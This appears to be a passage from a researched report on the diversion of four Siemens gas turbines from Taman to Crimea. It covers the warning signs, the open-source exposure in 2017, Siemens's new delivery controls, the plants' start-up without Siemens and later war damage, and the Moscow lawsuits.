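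Siemens also had a legal reason to hold the parts back. According to TPE, some of them were still in Siemens' warehouses in March 2017. Sending them from Germany would have been a new export, and after September 2016 Siemens could hardly have claimed that it had no reasonable cause to suspect their destination. The refusal shows that Siemens had become suspicious by the autumn, but it is little evidence of what the company had believed in August.

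### The visit to the turbines

A post-shipment check is an end-use check made after delivery, usually by inspecting the goods where they should be. Siemens seems to have made one. A source told Kommersant that the turbines left for the Krasnodar region on 28 October 2016, that Siemens then asked for confirmation that they were there, and that a Siemens delegation was allowed to see them. The date suggests that the turbines had stayed in St Petersburg for at least two months after the handover. Coynash gave a different account a month later, writing that only two turbines had reached the region and that Siemens had proposed a check.

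If the visit took place, Siemens would have found the turbines in the region named in the contract, with no power station being built around them. The turbines' location was reassuring, but it could change within days, and a single visit could not protect against a move eight months later. The lack of construction was more informative, but Siemens already knew about it.

Repeated visits might have exposed the diversion earlier. In *Turbinenlieferung auf die von Russland völkerrechtswidrig annektierte Halbinsel Krim*, Beck, Baerbock and other Green members of the German parliament (2017) cited a Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung report that TPE had the turbines refitted between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, and that Interautomatika, the controls firm part-owned by Siemens, took part. An inspector who returned in the spring of 2017 would have had a fair chance of seeing that work or being turned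 away. Either would have justified going to court before the turbines left the Russian mainland. Siemens did not sue until July, when they were already in Crimea.

### Whether Siemens refused to buy the turbines back

Only a buy-back would have removed the risk completely, and TPE and Siemens disagree about whether Siemens turned one down. In a statement on 28 July 2017, carried in Reuters' *Russia's TPE says Siemens declined to buy back turbines* (2017), TPE said that in 2016 it had officially offered Siemens the turbines and announced an open tender, that Siemens had declined, and that TPE had then sold them to another company.

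A week earlier Siemens had said that it "renewed its offer to buy back the equipment and annul the original contract". "Renewed" implies an earlier offer, but the statement gives no date for it. Siemens was already pressing to reverse the deal in the second week of July 2017, so the earlier offer may have been only days old. The two statements are therefore compatible, as Siemens could have declined in 2016 and changed its mind once the turbines were in Crimea.

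TPE's version has some support from before the scandal. Kommersant's anonymous source said in November 2016 that Siemens had been offered the equipment back for a refund and had not agreed. The source may well have been close to TPE, but the claim was published before TPE needed an excuse for moving the turbines. Siemens declined to comment.

However, the order of events in TPE's statement is wrong. OAO TPE had agreed the sale to "a different company" before 2016, so the sale did not follow a refusal by Siemens that year. It is unclear what TPE offered Siemens. Kommersant's source described a simple refund, but TPE mentioned the offer together with the open tender, where the starting price was about €55 million more than the basic price of the four turbines. It would have been understandable for Siemens to decline to pay that much to an insolvent company for turbines the company no longer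 owned, but refusing a refund at the original price would be much harder to defend, given what Siemens says it had realised by September.

Siemens probably declined some kind of offer in 2016. It has never directly denied TPE's claim in its published statements. The offer letter and Siemens's reply would settle the matter if they show the price and which TPE company was selling.

In autumn 2016 the customer was, by its own account, willing to cooperate, but by July 2017 Siemens had lost that chance to get the turbines back. A fund manager at UBS, a large Siemens shareholder, told Reuters that a company can ask for its products back but can do little if the customer won't cooperate.

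### Public signs in the last six months

From December 2016 Russian officials gave several explanations of where the turbines would go and how Crimea would get turbines. On 27 December Chemezov said that two of TPE's four turbines were for Taman and two for Grozny, in Chechnya. Grozny is outside the Krasnodar region, so Chemezov, who headed the buyer's parent group, was publicly describing a breach of the contract, though not of sanctions. In February 2017 he said that Rostec might get turbines for Crimea from Iran. This could have reassured Siemens, because with Iranian turbines Rostec would not need to send the Taman ones to Crimea.

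In March 2017 Nikolai Rotmistrov, the Siemens manager, told Reuters that the company had supplied the turbines. "Taman is a territory of the Russian Federation, we do not violate sanctions," he said, in UNIAN's translation. His statements were literally true, but Siemens had been withholding equipment for months because it doubted that the turbines would stay in Taman, and his published remarks don't mention those doubts. Disclosing them publicly would have alerted the German government and made it harder to move the turbines quietly. Siemens might also have lost business in Russia, a loss TPE had already threatened.

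The Iranian plan then collapsed. In April Energy Minister Novak admitted that the Crimean plants had a problem with equipment. He mentioned the option of using equipment bought before the sanctions and stored in Russia. The Siemens turbines did not quite fit this description, since TPE had ordered them after the EU ban, but there were probably few other large turbines in storage there. Later that month Alexei Chaliy, a Crimean politician, told Reuters that the plants "were designed for Siemens turbines".

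In early June OOO TPE largely revealed the turbines' identity in its own tenders. On 2 June it sought certification for four gas turbine modules of type "TPE-180". Kommersant's sources were sure that these were the Siemens turbines, because TPE had no factory that could make such machines. Four days later the company said it had bought four turbines for Crimea on the secondary market and had Russian firms modernise them. On 8 June it published another tender, which listed a Siemens SGT5-2000E turbine and a Siemens generator among the components of each 235 MW unit.

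By 8 June the builder of the Crimean plants had announced that it owned four turbines for them, and its own documents showed that they were a Siemens model. The first photographs from Sevastopol appeared on 29 June. Siemens probably had enough time in those three weeks to demand an inspection, alert the German government and ask a Russian court to freeze the turbines, though the court might have refused. Siemens has not described any steps it took in that time. On 6 July it still said it had no reason to believe the turbines were destined for Crimea.

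### Was Siemens deceived, or did it ignore the signs?

Siemens describes itself as the victim of a state-owned customer that lied. The German government took much the same view and held the two TPE companies responsible for moving the turbines. The government was not neutral, since Siemens had reportedly consulted it before the sale and it had raised no objection. But the deception is well documented. OAO TPE kept confirming the destination after it had agreed to sell the turbines to the company that was building in Crimea. Siemens did eventually stop deliveries, and faced a police inquiry and threats to its Russian business as a result.

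Critics reply that a careful company would not have believed the promises for so long. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, pointed out that by summer 2016 it was publicly known that a Taman plant was unlikely to be built soon. Beck and colleagues added that the EU had sanctioned Chemezov in September 2014 because of TPE's plans to build power stations in Crimea, half a year before Siemens signed with his subsidiary. Kaeser told Der Spiegel that the project had clear partners, financing and a designated site with some initial preparations. Yet by the handover one partner was insolvent, and the tender to find an investor had failed. When the interviewer objected that nobody had moved any earth at the site, Kaeser said this had become apparent only long after the purchase, which explains the order in March 2015 but not the handover in August 2016.

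The two accounts are partly compatible, because a customer can deceive a seller who also has good reason to be suspicious. The critics are more convincing about the period up to the handover. By then Siemens could have known of the failed tender, the insolvency and the excess capacity, and it may also have read the Reuters report, depending on which day in August it handed over the turbines. Its defence is stronger from September, when it withheld parts and apparently sent people to look at the turbines. But it then seems to have done little more until the turbines were in Crimea.

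Euromaidan Press goes further, arguing that Siemens probably agreed to the diversion from the start and later changed its mind. It argues that a €213 million contract was too small to justify the scandal unless there was a political bargain behind it. But the small sum could equally be a reason for the company not to break the law. The contract also mattered more to Siemens managers in Russia, where it equalled more than a sixth of the group's annual sales of about €1.2 billion, so they had more to lose by cancelling than the board in Munich did. Withholding parts delayed the project that Siemens was supposedly helping, which is also evidence against a lasting agreement with TPE.

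Internal records could show which account is right. The most useful would be the file on the "very careful" investigation that Kaeser described. If Siemens staff asked for proof of ownership, financing and a building permit, and TPE gave them forged or misleading papers, TPE deceived a diligent seller. If the file contains little more than TPE's letters, Siemens relied on promises when it had reasonable cause to suspect them. Messages about the failed tender in July 2016 would show whether anyone proposed delaying the handover, and who decided against it. The minutes of Interautomatika's supervisory board, where Siemens had two seats, would show whether news of the Crimean work reached Siemens headquarters in Munich.

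Such records could also show that different people at Siemens knew different things. According to Brussels Signal's *German court puts ex-Siemens executives on trial for alleged Russian sanctions-busting* (2025), Hamburg prosecutors charged five people over the exports, and a court has sent two of them to trial and dropped the case against the other three. If the prosecutors are right about what the accused knew, TPE may have deceived the board in Munich with its confirmations, but not the people handling the sale.

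## How the move to Crimea was exposed, July 2017

Construction machinery enthusiasts were the first to show the turbines in Crimea. On 29 June 2017, their page on the Russian social network VKontakte published photographs of large objects under tarpaulins in Sevastopol. According to EnergyWatch's *Siemens turbines turn up in Crimea despite sanctions*, the caption was "a new mission arrives at the power plant in Sevastopol". Euromaidan Press' *Powering the Anschluss* adds that the narrator of an accompanying video said the cargo was turbines for the plant and had come ashore at Kamyshov Bay, one of the city's harbours.

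On 5 July Reuters reported, in a story carried by Fox Business, that two Siemens turbines had reached Crimea. It cited three anonymous sources, who were a person close to the project, an official in Crimea's energy sector and an employee of a company involved. The person close to the project identified the model as the SGT5-2000E and said that workers were already preparing the Sevastopol site for installation. That person and the official said the turbines had come from Taman. Siemens spokesman Wolfram Trost replied that "Siemens has not delivered turbines to Crimea". He cited client confidentiality and did not answer when Reuters asked whether the company knew that someone else had shipped them there.

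On 7 July Siemens set up a task force to investigate what it called rumours. It said it had "no credible evidence about actual deliveries" (Reuters, *Siemens says investigating reports its turbines sent to Crimea*, 2017). The same day, a Russian official confirmed to the German ambassador in Moscow that two of the four turbines had gone to Crimea. The German government disclosed the confirmation in September, in its answer to the Green MPs.

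On Monday 10 July, Siemens changed its position and said that "reliable sources" had told it at least two of the four turbine sets were in Crimea "against our will". In the same statement, quoted in domain-b's *Siemens vows legal action as gas turbines diverted to Crimea* (2017), Siemens said the customer had promised in writing numerous times over the previous months that this would not happen. Siemens did not name its sources, but the German government may well have been one, since it had known about the diversion for three days and had the same figure. The same day, President Putin's spokesman said the turbines going into the Crimean plants were made in Russia from Russian components (Reuters' *Kremlin says power turbines in Crimea are made in Russia* (2017)), but another Russian official had already told the ambassador otherwise.

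### The second pair at Feodosia

By then the other two turbines had also reached Crimea, at Feodosia on the south-eastern coast. On 8 July InformNapalm, a group of volunteer investigators, published photographs of four cylindrical objects on the quay there, covered with the same blue and grey tarpaulins seen in Sevastopol. A forum user posted what he said were stills from a local webcam.

Two Reuters reporters then went to the port. Armed men kept them out, but they could see the equipment from outside, and Reuters footage of it is dated 9 July. Two days later they saw workers around it in the same blue uniforms they had seen at the Simferopol and Sevastopol building sites. On the evening of 12 July a convoy of police cars and jeeps escorted one set of equipment out of the port. When the reporters asked a Crimean official whether these were Siemens turbines, he answered, "Come on, we can't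 talk about that."

In *Russia appears to deliver more turbines to Crimea*, Zverev (2017) wrote only that the turbines appeared to have arrived and that Reuters had not independently confirmed who made them. Reuters also corrected its headline to make clear that the equipment only appeared to be turbines. Siemens removed most of the doubt on 21 July, when it said it had credible information that all four turbines had been modified locally and moved to Crimea.

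| | First pair, Sevastopol | Second pair, Feodosia |
|---|---|---|
| Tug left the Russian mainland | 25 June | 6 July |
| Tug reached Crimea | 27 June | 8 July |
| First photographs online | 29 June | 8 July |
| Reuters report | 5 July | 12 July |
| Siemens acknowledged the move | 10 July | 21 July |

### TPE's claim about the secondary market

TPE offered a different explanation on 6 July. It said it had bought four turbines for Crimea on the secondary market and that Russian factories and engineering firms had modernised them. It did not name the maker or the seller, according to Reuters' *Russian firm says bought turbines for Crimea on secondary market* (2017). Euromaidan Press's long chronology dates this statement to 6 June, and the account of June above follows it, but the July date must be right because Reuters reported the statement on 6 July as new and as a response to its own story.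 TPE had therefore revealed its turbines in June only through tender documents, which Kommersant reported in the middle of that month.

The claim that the turbines came from the "secondary market" was true in a narrow sense, because OOO TPE had bought them from a previous owner, its sister company OAO TPE, rather than the manufacturer. But the term suggests used machines from an unrelated seller, and Siemens told Bushuev that it doubted such a market existed.

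A TPE representative told the Russian site Life that the turbines had changed so much that they could no longer be called the original maker's. One source told RBC, a Russian business outlet, that it was now a different product. Another told RBC that there had been no serious modernisation and that people were claiming it to protect Siemens. Even if true, the claim would have been a weak defence, because a modified gas turbine is still a gas turbine under the EU ban, and work done in Russia could not change whether the original export from Hamburg had been lawful.

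TPE's own representatives contradicted its story at about the same time, telling a Sevastopol news site that the turbines came from Siemens. On 28 July a company representative said so publicly, in the statement that blamed Siemens for refusing to buy them back. This came a day after the EU gave initial approval to sanctions on more Russians over the affair, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Technopromexport finally admits turbines in occupied Crimea are from Siemens*.

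### What the evidence could prove

Reuters's three sources gave the turbines' model, route and intended power station, which photographs could not show. In the first week of July, a source close to the project also told Reuters that the second pair would go to Feodosia that month, and equipment of the right kind then appeared there. This is a good reason to believe that the sources had inside knowledge of the project. But readers could not judge how each source knew, or whether all three were repeating the same information. Reuters also said that it could not determine what Siemens had known.

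The photographs showed that large equipment had reached two Crimean ports, and roughly when. Each port had four large cylinders, which was consistent with two turbines and their generators. The cylinders' dimensions also matched published pictures of Siemens equipment.

The tarpaulins in the photographs hid any maker's plate, and an Iranian turbine built under a Siemens licence would presumably have had much the same outline. TPE made that explanation unlikely by saying that its talks with the Iranian maker, Mapna, had failed. The photographs also could not show that these were the four turbines sold for Taman. An industry specialist told Reuters that Russian power stations had already started up 18 turbines of the same model, so in principle TPE could have bought used ones. The evidence linking the turbines to Taman came from the insiders and, before them, from TPE's tenders.

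Ship movements separately linked the turbines to the Russian mainland. Euromaidan Press' *Two more Siemens turbines delivered to occupied Crimea by same company* describes how Kateryna Yaresko, an analyst with the monitoring group of the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews, traced the shipments through a tug called Squall. It was the only vessel to leave Feodosia on 8 July. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and the public website MarineTraffic had stored the tug's earlier route.

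The tug Squall made two very similar trips. On 25 June it left Port Kavkaz, on the Russian side of the Kerch Strait, detoured 9 km to the north-east and then sailed to Kamyshov Bay, docking on the evening of 27 June. On 6 July it left Kavkaz again, detoured 12 km in the same direction and entered Feodosia at 5:31 a.m. on 8 July. The detours make sense if the tug was collecting a loaded pontoon. Yaresko identified the pontoon as Damen Riverstar 3, owned by Sovfracht, a Russian shipping company under US sanctions.

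Tracking data show where a vessel is but not what it carries. BlackSeaNews' *Blacklist* (2016), a register of foreign ships that had entered Crimea, warns that the tracking system also recorded port calls by ships that were only sheltering from a storm. A mistake about Squall is unlikely because its two arrivals match the dates and places of two sets of photographs. The method also depended on the crew leaving the transmitter on. Bellingcat's *From Crimea to Iran* (2024) reports that ships carrying grain out of Crimea have since switched theirs off to hide their location.

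Company records were most useful for showing how close Siemens was to the work in Crimea. On 8 July Reuters, as relayed by UNIAN, reported that Interautomatika was one of the firms hired to install and commission the turbines. Three sources described the firm's role, and public records confirmed that Siemens held a minority stake. On its Russian website, Siemens called Interautomatika a "Solution Partner". Euromaidan Press lists OAO TPE among the other shareholders, with 17.34%. OAO TPE, which bought the turbines, and Siemens, which sold them through its joint venture, therefore both owned part of a firm hired to install them.

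Reuters and RBC relied on their sources for evidence that Interautomatika had worked on the turbines, because ownership records could not show this. RBC reported that the firm had helped to change the turbines' automation. Siemens promised to investigate and later said that Interautomatika had agreed in writing to stop any activities connected with Crimea, which suggests that the firm had been involved there. The EU's listing of the firm in August also supports the sources' account.

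### What could still be done

Outsiders found the first pair of turbines within two days of its arrival in Crimea and the second pair on the day it arrived. Siemens took 13 days each time to acknowledge the move. It had good reason to want more than a blurred picture before accusing a Russian state company, but it could judge the pictures better than anyone because its engineers knew the turbines' exact dimensions and how the company packed them for transport. The public had to rely on a side-by-side comparison posted on Facebook.

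The delay mattered most in the first week. If Yaresko's reconstruction is right, the second pair of turbines was still on the Russian mainland when the Sevastopol photographs appeared, and stayed there until 6 July. Siemens could have asked TPE for immediate access to all four turbines, and the German government could have reminded Putin of his promise to Gabriel. A forum user had named the pontoon on 30 June, and it and the tug Squall had already brought five transformers to Kamyshov Bay in May. Anyone tracking the tug would have seen it return to Kavkaz on 3 July and leave again on 6 July, about two days before it reached Feodosia.

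There were signs on land too. On 29 June the gas company in Feodosia closed half of a boulevard to raise a pipe above the road. It told a local news site that oversized equipment for the Simferopol power station would pass underneath.

An earlier alarm probably would not have stopped the second shipment. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2017/1418* (Council of the European Union, 2017) holds Andrei Cherezov, a Russian deputy energy minister, partly responsible for the decision to transfer the turbines, so TPE was not acting alone. But if TPE had refused access in early July, Siemens could have sued while two of the turbines were still outside Crimea. It sued on 11 July, three days after the second pair had landed.

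After that, Siemens could seek the turbines' return or make them hard to use. Getting them back became less realistic as construction progressed. Siemens later argued in court that recovering them after installation would be "difficult if not impossible", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Court once more rejects Siemens request to impound turbines supplied to Crimea*. The company could still refuse to help with installation and commissioning, as it had announced on 7 July. Ten industry specialists interviewed by Reuters, in a story relayed by UNIAN, expected serious difficulties without the company's help, but most thought Russian engineers could start the turbines anyway.

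### Would serial numbers, trackers or inspections have helped?

The photographs did not establish whether these were the turbines sold for Taman. Serial numbers would have settled that and immediately disproved the claim that the turbines had been bought on the secondary market. But someone has to get close enough to read them, and at Feodosia armed men kept reporters outside the gate. Nor would serial numbers have revealed the move any sooner.

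A location device could have exposed the move sooner. Sevastopol is far enough from Taman for an ordinary satellite tracker to distinguish the two, and an alert when the first pair left on 25 June would have come four days before the photographs and 11 days before the second pair sailed. But TPE had the turbines for months and reportedly had them refitted in that time, so its contractors could have found and removed a tracker. Siemens would then have needed a contract that entitled it to an immediate inspection if the signal was lost. None of the published accounts mentions such a device.

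Remote monitoring by the manufacturer would not have revealed the move, because it works only once a turbine is installed and connected. Siemens might have learned from it later that the turbines were running. On 3 July, between the two shipments, RBC reported that the Russian Energy Ministry would stop foreign makers from receiving such data directly. Cherezov, the deputy minister, said that foreign makers "should not have direct access to the turbine". A source close to the ministry told RBC that the measure had nothing to do with Crimea.

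Scheduled inspections might have caught the refit, but they would probably have detected the move later than the photographers did. With monthly visits, an inspector would have found the turbines missing an average of about two weeks after they left.

A camera at the storage site would have closed most of that gap. In April 2015 the Russian Energy Ministry had asked OAO TPE for weekly reports, including video monitoring, on the construction of the Crimean plants. Siemens could have asked the same company for live video of the four stored turbines. TPE might have refused or cut the feed, but Siemens would have known the same day.

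## Siemens's new delivery rule and the start-up of the Crimean plants, 2017 to 2019

On 21 July 2017, Siemens acknowledged that all four turbines were in Crimea and announced four measures. It would sell its stake in Interautomatika, end a licence agreement with Russian companies, halt deliveries of power equipment to Russian state-controlled customers, and replace or suspend its two representatives on Interautomatika's supervisory board. During the halt, it would set up a permanent new control on deliveries to Russia, which it said went far beyond what the law required. Siemens also said it had found no sign that it had broken export rules itself.

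### The four measures

The sale of its 45.7% stake in Interautomatika meant that Siemens would no longer part-own a firm that reportedly had a contract to start up the turbines in Crimea. This protected Siemens more than it hindered the Crimean project. The firm's engineers would keep their knowledge of Siemens equipment, and Siemens would lose the board seats it could use to ask whether Interautomatika was keeping its written promise to stop work in Crimea.

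Siemens replaced its two representatives on Interautomatika's board as part of an internal investigation. People at Interautomatika had known since early 2016 that TPE was equipping Crimean plants, and Siemens needed to find out whether the two representatives had known too. Replacing them would not by itself get such news to headquarters in Munich sooner. Siemens would also have had to require its board members to report any work connected with Crimea, and it announced no such requirement.

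The licence agreement covered equipment for combined-cycle power stations. Siemens did not name the Russian companies or explain what they had done. It was probably concerned that they could use its designs to build some of the equipment it was refusing to supply. Ending a licence takes away the right to use the designs, but the licensee's engineers still know how to build the equipment. Siemens had also only begun to terminate the agreement.

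The halt in deliveries had the most immediate effect, because it blocked any delivery of the last three of the seven turbines OAO TPE had ordered. But it was temporary, and it depended on who owned the customer. An ownership test fit the Taman case, because Rostec owned both the buyer and the company that took the turbines to Crimea. A private buyer could resell a turbine to Rostec just as easily, so Siemens also needed a control that applied to the equipment, whoever bought it.

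### How controlled delivery works

Siemens described the new control in a few sentences. It has three steps:

1. Siemens confirms that the equipment can go into place at the final destination named in the contract. Until then, nothing leaves.
2. Siemens controls the delivery to the site.
3. Siemens staff install the equipment on its foundation.

The confirmation is the pre-shipment check that was missing in January 2016. Taman had no builder and no construction under way at the time, so Siemens would have had to hold the turbines back. By chief executive Joe Kaeser's account, Siemens handed them over in 2016 after finding no evidence of diversion, whereas the new rule requires evidence that the buyer's account is true.

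How strict the rule is depends on what Siemens accepts as confirmation, which it did not specify. A finished foundation is the obvious test, because Siemens's staff will need one to install the turbine and an engineer can inspect it in a day. If Siemens accepted a letter from the customer instead, it would again be relying on end-use assurances from the company it was supposed to be checking.

Controlled delivery eliminates the time between handover and installation. TPE received the turbines in August 2016 and had them for about ten months, long enough to refit them and ship them across the Black Sea. If Siemens keeps control until a turbine reaches its foundation, the buyer never has one that is ready to transport.

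Installation makes diversion much harder but not impossible. To move an installed SGT5-2000E, the owner would have to disconnect a 189-tonne engine from its generator, fuel supply and exhaust system, lift it out and do without its electricity. Few owners would do that in secret. However, the rule as Siemens announced it includes no inspections after installation, no location device and no right to take the equipment back. It also controls only where a turbine stands. If TPE had built a real power station at Taman, it could have sent the electricity to Crimea through the Kerch Strait cables. TPE had promised not to do this, but the new rule would not have revealed a breach.

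The rule also has a commercial cost. A developer can still order turbines before the tender for a power station, which Möller had said was common, but if the project stalls, someone has to store the finished turbines, perhaps for years. Buyers may prefer a manufacturer that delivers on the agreed date and asks fewer questions.

Siemens announced the rule only for Russia. Its spokesman Wolfram Trost told Reuters that the affair had not led to a wider compliance review. But Siemens said it was reviewing how its subsidiaries around the world might cooperate on deliveries to Russia. That review could have closed the route that Vedomosti's sources had described in 2015, in which TPE would buy spare parts from Siemens in China or Iran.

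Within Russia, only SGTT and OOO Siemens, a wholly owned Moscow subsidiary, could take on new gas turbine business. This would give Siemens fewer sellers to supervise, but one of them, SGTT, had made the Taman sale. The EU ban did not directly bind either company because both were Russian, so the rule would depend on Siemens's willingness to enforce it on itself.

### The Tatarstan contract

Five months later, on 18 December 2017, Siemens (2017) announced the first large sale under the new rule, a €380 million contract for a 495 MW combined-cycle plant in Tatarstan, a Russian region on the Volga. The buyer, Nizhnekamskneftekhim, was a petrochemical company that wanted its own electricity. Siemens would supply two SGT5-2000Es, the same model that TPE had taken to Crimea, and build the whole plant with the Turkish contractor ENKA.

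Siemens did not mention the delivery rule in its announcement. But Vikhrov's *Siemens Signs On To Sell More Turbines To Russia* cites a report by the Russian outlet RBC that the company had given an assurance that it would "retain full control over the supply and installation of the equipment". Vikhrov also notes that the halt on deliveries to state-controlled customers did not apply because the buyer's parent, TAIF, was privately owned.

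The contract is consistent with the rule but barely tests it. As general contractor, Siemens would have had people on site even without the rule. The buyer had an existing industrial complex and a clear use for the electricity, and it planned to fuel the turbines with gas from its own production. None of this was true of TPE at Taman. A harder test would be a customer that had paid for a turbine but had no foundation for it, and there is no public example of Siemens refusing to deliver in such a case.

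The deal's price included a 13-year service agreement, which the two sides had not yet signed. Such an agreement goes further than the rule because it also works as a series of post-shipment checks. Engineers who visit a turbine regularly will notice if it has gone, and the buyer has a reason to let them in because it wants the maintenance.

### Starting the turbines without Siemens

In Crimea, Siemens could withhold only what it had not yet supplied, so it refused to provide commissioning, warranty and service. Many people expected this to matter a great deal, as Siemens itself had in 2015. The Russian commentator Ruvinsky (2017), in *In Siemens Turbines Scandal, Russia Has Most to Lose*, wrote that the turbines might prove impossible to put into operation. Even if they ran, he expected them to run less well and for less time without Siemens's specialists, software and parts.

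There were good reasons to think so. No Russian company had ever started a Siemens turbine without the manufacturer's help, according to *Russia Obtains Gas Turbines for Crimea, But Can It Turn Them On?*, a Reuters story published by VOA. The control system runs on Siemens's software. The turbine blades need replacing after three to four years, and no Russian-owned company made blades that fitted. A Moscow lawyer said any firm that helped would face a "very high" risk of sanctions on its business in the EU or the United States.

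But most of the specialists Reuters interviewed thought Russian engineers could manage the start-up, and some people in Russia had at least watched turbines of this model being started. The Russian firm ROTEK and its partners serviced 13 similar Siemens turbines. ROTEK would not say whether TPE had approached it.

TPE may also have dealt with part of the software problem before Siemens withdrew. Interautomatika had reportedly worked on the turbines' automation, and according to UNIAN, TPE said on 28 July 2017 that it had adapted the turbines to the Crimean project. If that work included new controls, TPE no longer needed the help that Siemens was refusing.

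In June 2018, Russia's energy ministry announced the first successful test run, of one unit at Simferopol (Reuters' *Russia Test-Fires Sanctions-Busting Crimea Turbine* (2018)). Interfax's *First power units of Crimean TPPs to launch in October 2018* (2018) reports that by early September engineers had finished start-up work on the first units and were completing trials. Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, later said that the first unit at each plant had supplied electricity without interruption since 1 October. The second units followed by 18 March 2019, when President Putin opened both plants and they began working at full capacity, according to Reuters' *Putin, in Crimea for Annexation Anniversary, Launches Power Stations* (2019).

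The people who started up the turbines have still not been publicly identified. Rostec (2019) credits TPE with building the plants but does not name the engineers involved in the start-up. In 2017 TPE had said only that "Russian specialists and contractors" would service the turbines. The most likely candidates are people who had worked on the same model elsewhere in Russia. The risk of sanctions would have given any firm that did this work a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

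### How long the refusal delayed the plants

The first units started about nine months late. The original target was the end of 2017, but the start was first postponed to mid-2018, probably in part because Siemens refused to release parts. By 2018 the target was the end of May. In June the government extended it to 1 September, and the units started a month later. The government had expected the second units by November, but they took about four months longer.

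Siemens's refusal to provide parts and help therefore delayed the first units by at most nine months, and probably by less. Large construction projects often run late for ordinary reasons, and the turbines did not reach Crimea until the summer of 2017. The delay after Siemens publicly refused to help with commissioning was only about four months.

### Output and condition since 2019

There is no sign that the plants lost capacity because Siemens stayed away. Global Energy Monitor lists the two Simferopol units at 245.5 and 244.7 MW, and the Russian weekly Argumenty Nedeli's *Под Севастополем вновь повреждена Балаклавская ТЭС* (2026) gives 496.8 MW for Sevastopol. The total, 987 MW, is 5% more than the 940 MW TPE had planned. These are official ratings rather than measured output, so they do not show how often the turbines broke down or how efficiently they ran.

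If the specialists were right about the replacement interval, the first two turbines needed new blades by October 2022 at the latest. Yet Global Energy Monitor describes the Simferopol plant as operational in December 2023, more than five years after its first unit started. Its engineers must have found replacements, repaired the old blades or run them for longer than Siemens would advise. In 2017 people in the industry had suggested buying copies from China, making them in Russia or getting originals through intermediaries. Nobody has shown publicly which of these TPE used, if any.

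The war finally put one of the plants out of action. Ukraine began a sustained campaign against Crimea's power system in June 2026. NV's *Crimea to face dark, cold winter after Ukrainian strikes* (2026) reports that the Sevastopol plant, officially called Balaklava, had not returned to service by late August after a strike on 14 July. Radio Svoboda's *Українське командування підтвердило удар по Балаклавській ТЕС у окупованому Севастополі* cites the Ukrainian command as saying a strike had damaged the machine hall and the cooling system of one SGT5-2000E there. Argumenty Nedeli relayed unconfirmed reports of another hit on the plant in August.

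The Simferopol plant, officially Tavriya or Tavricheskaya, survived three strikes in June. At the end of August it was the only major power source left on the peninsula, with about 470 MW against a typical January demand of 1,780 MW. Conditions have since worsened. In November the authorities in Sevastopol acknowledged that the city was getting only about half the power it needed (The Insider, *Summer was nothing compared to this*, 2026). On 26 November the Russian-installed authorities reported a power failure across the whole peninsula and blamed it on an accident (15min, *Okupuotame Kryme*). Neither report makes clear whether the Simferopol turbines are damaged. Repairs at Sevastopol are presumably harder without Siemens, but continued strikes would delay them anyway.

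### How much leverage Siemens had

By withholding service, Siemens delayed the project by some months and probably made it more expensive, but it did not stop the plants from running for more than seven years. TPE was well placed to do without the manufacturer because it had bought a well-established model that many Russian engineers knew and had the backing of a government determined to finish the plants. The threat of sanctions meant little to OAO TPE, which the United States had already sanctioned in 2015. A private buyer with a newer model and business abroad to protect would have found it harder to manage alone.

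The turbines themselves were much harder to replace. A Russian prototype of a large gas turbine failed its tests in December 2017, after the Siemens machines had reached Crimea (DW, *Can Russia build turbines as well as Siemens?*, 2018). In February 2024 Rostec proposed another 250 MW for Crimea by 2027–2028, mostly with Russian turbines. Global Energy Monitor now gives 2029 as the planned start for the combined-cycle unit at Simferopol. That schedule includes building the unit, and the war has probably slowed it, so it is only roughly comparable with the schedules of the earlier plants. But Siemens had far more leverage while it could still refuse to hand over the turbines, before August 2016, than afterwards.

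## Lawsuits, sanctions and the Hamburg prosecution, 2017 to 2026

Siemens could decide on its own not to service the turbines, but it needed a court order to recover them. The seller, SGTT, and both TPE companies were Russian, so Siemens sued in Moscow, in the state-owned buyer's home courts. The EU and the United States sanctioned the buyer's side, and prosecutors in Hamburg investigated people involved in the export from Germany.

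### The lawsuits in Moscow

Siemens sued in the Moscow Arbitration Court, a state court for commercial disputes. According to Akin Gump's *Russia Sanctions* (2017), a law firm's note, Siemens wanted the court to make TPE return the turbines to their original destination and to stop TPE from taking other Siemens equipment to Crimea.

Returning the turbines to Taman would not have achieved much by itself. Taman still had no power station to put them in, so TPE would have had the same reason to move them again. To prevent that, Siemens would also have needed to buy the turbines back, as it was offering to do at the time, or have someone guard them.

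SGTT brought a second suit, against both TPE companies. It was better placed to sue than its German parent because it had signed the contract with OAO TPE. But it had no contract with OOO TPE, which now owned the turbines and was installing them.

While the cases were pending, Siemens tried to stop TPE's work by asking the court to impound the turbines. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Siemens argued that running the turbines would make them second-hand, reduce their value and make them hard to recover. The court refused at least twice. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported a refusal on 28 November 2017 as the end of the lawsuit, but the court had not yet ruled on the claim itself.

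The refusal to impound the turbines probably mattered more than the final judgment. If the court had impounded them, Siemens could have delayed the power stations for months even if it later lost the case. SGTT appealed, but the Ninth Arbitration Appeals Court ruled only on 14 March 2018, when it upheld the refusal, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Court confirms dismissal of Siemens lawsuit in Crimean turbines case*. About three months later, Russia announced the first test run at Simferopol.

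### The clauses survived, but TPE kept the turbines

In December 2017 the court rejected Siemens's claim. Meduza's *A Moscow court says Russia doesn’t have to give back the four* reports that the court also rejected TPE's counterclaim, which sought to invalidate the clauses that ruled out Crimea. On 10 January 2018 the court dismissed SGTT's suit, and the appeals court later upheld that decision.

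TPE argued that it had upgraded the turbines so heavily after buying them that the EU sanctions no longer applied. This was an odd argument to make in Moscow, because the dispute was about a contract and a Russian court had no duty to enforce EU sanctions. TPE may have meant that the clauses existed only to keep SGTT in compliance with the sanctions, and so served no purpose if the sanctions no longer covered the turbines. It may also have meant that the machines Siemens wanted back no longer existed in their original form.

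Either version would let any buyer easily avoid a final-destination clause by modifying the goods before moving them. A seller can guard against this by writing the clause to also cover modified goods and their main components.

Meduza reports TPE's argument but not the court's reasons, so it is unclear whether the court accepted it. The court didn't need to, because under ordinary contract law a clause binds the company that signed it. OAO TPE could therefore have broken a valid promise to SGTT while OOO TPE remained the lawful owner of the turbines. This would explain how the court could uphold the clauses and still leave the turbines in Crimea. It also fits the lawyer Nikolai Zaichenko's 2015 warning that a Russian supplier cannot forbid a buyer to resell.

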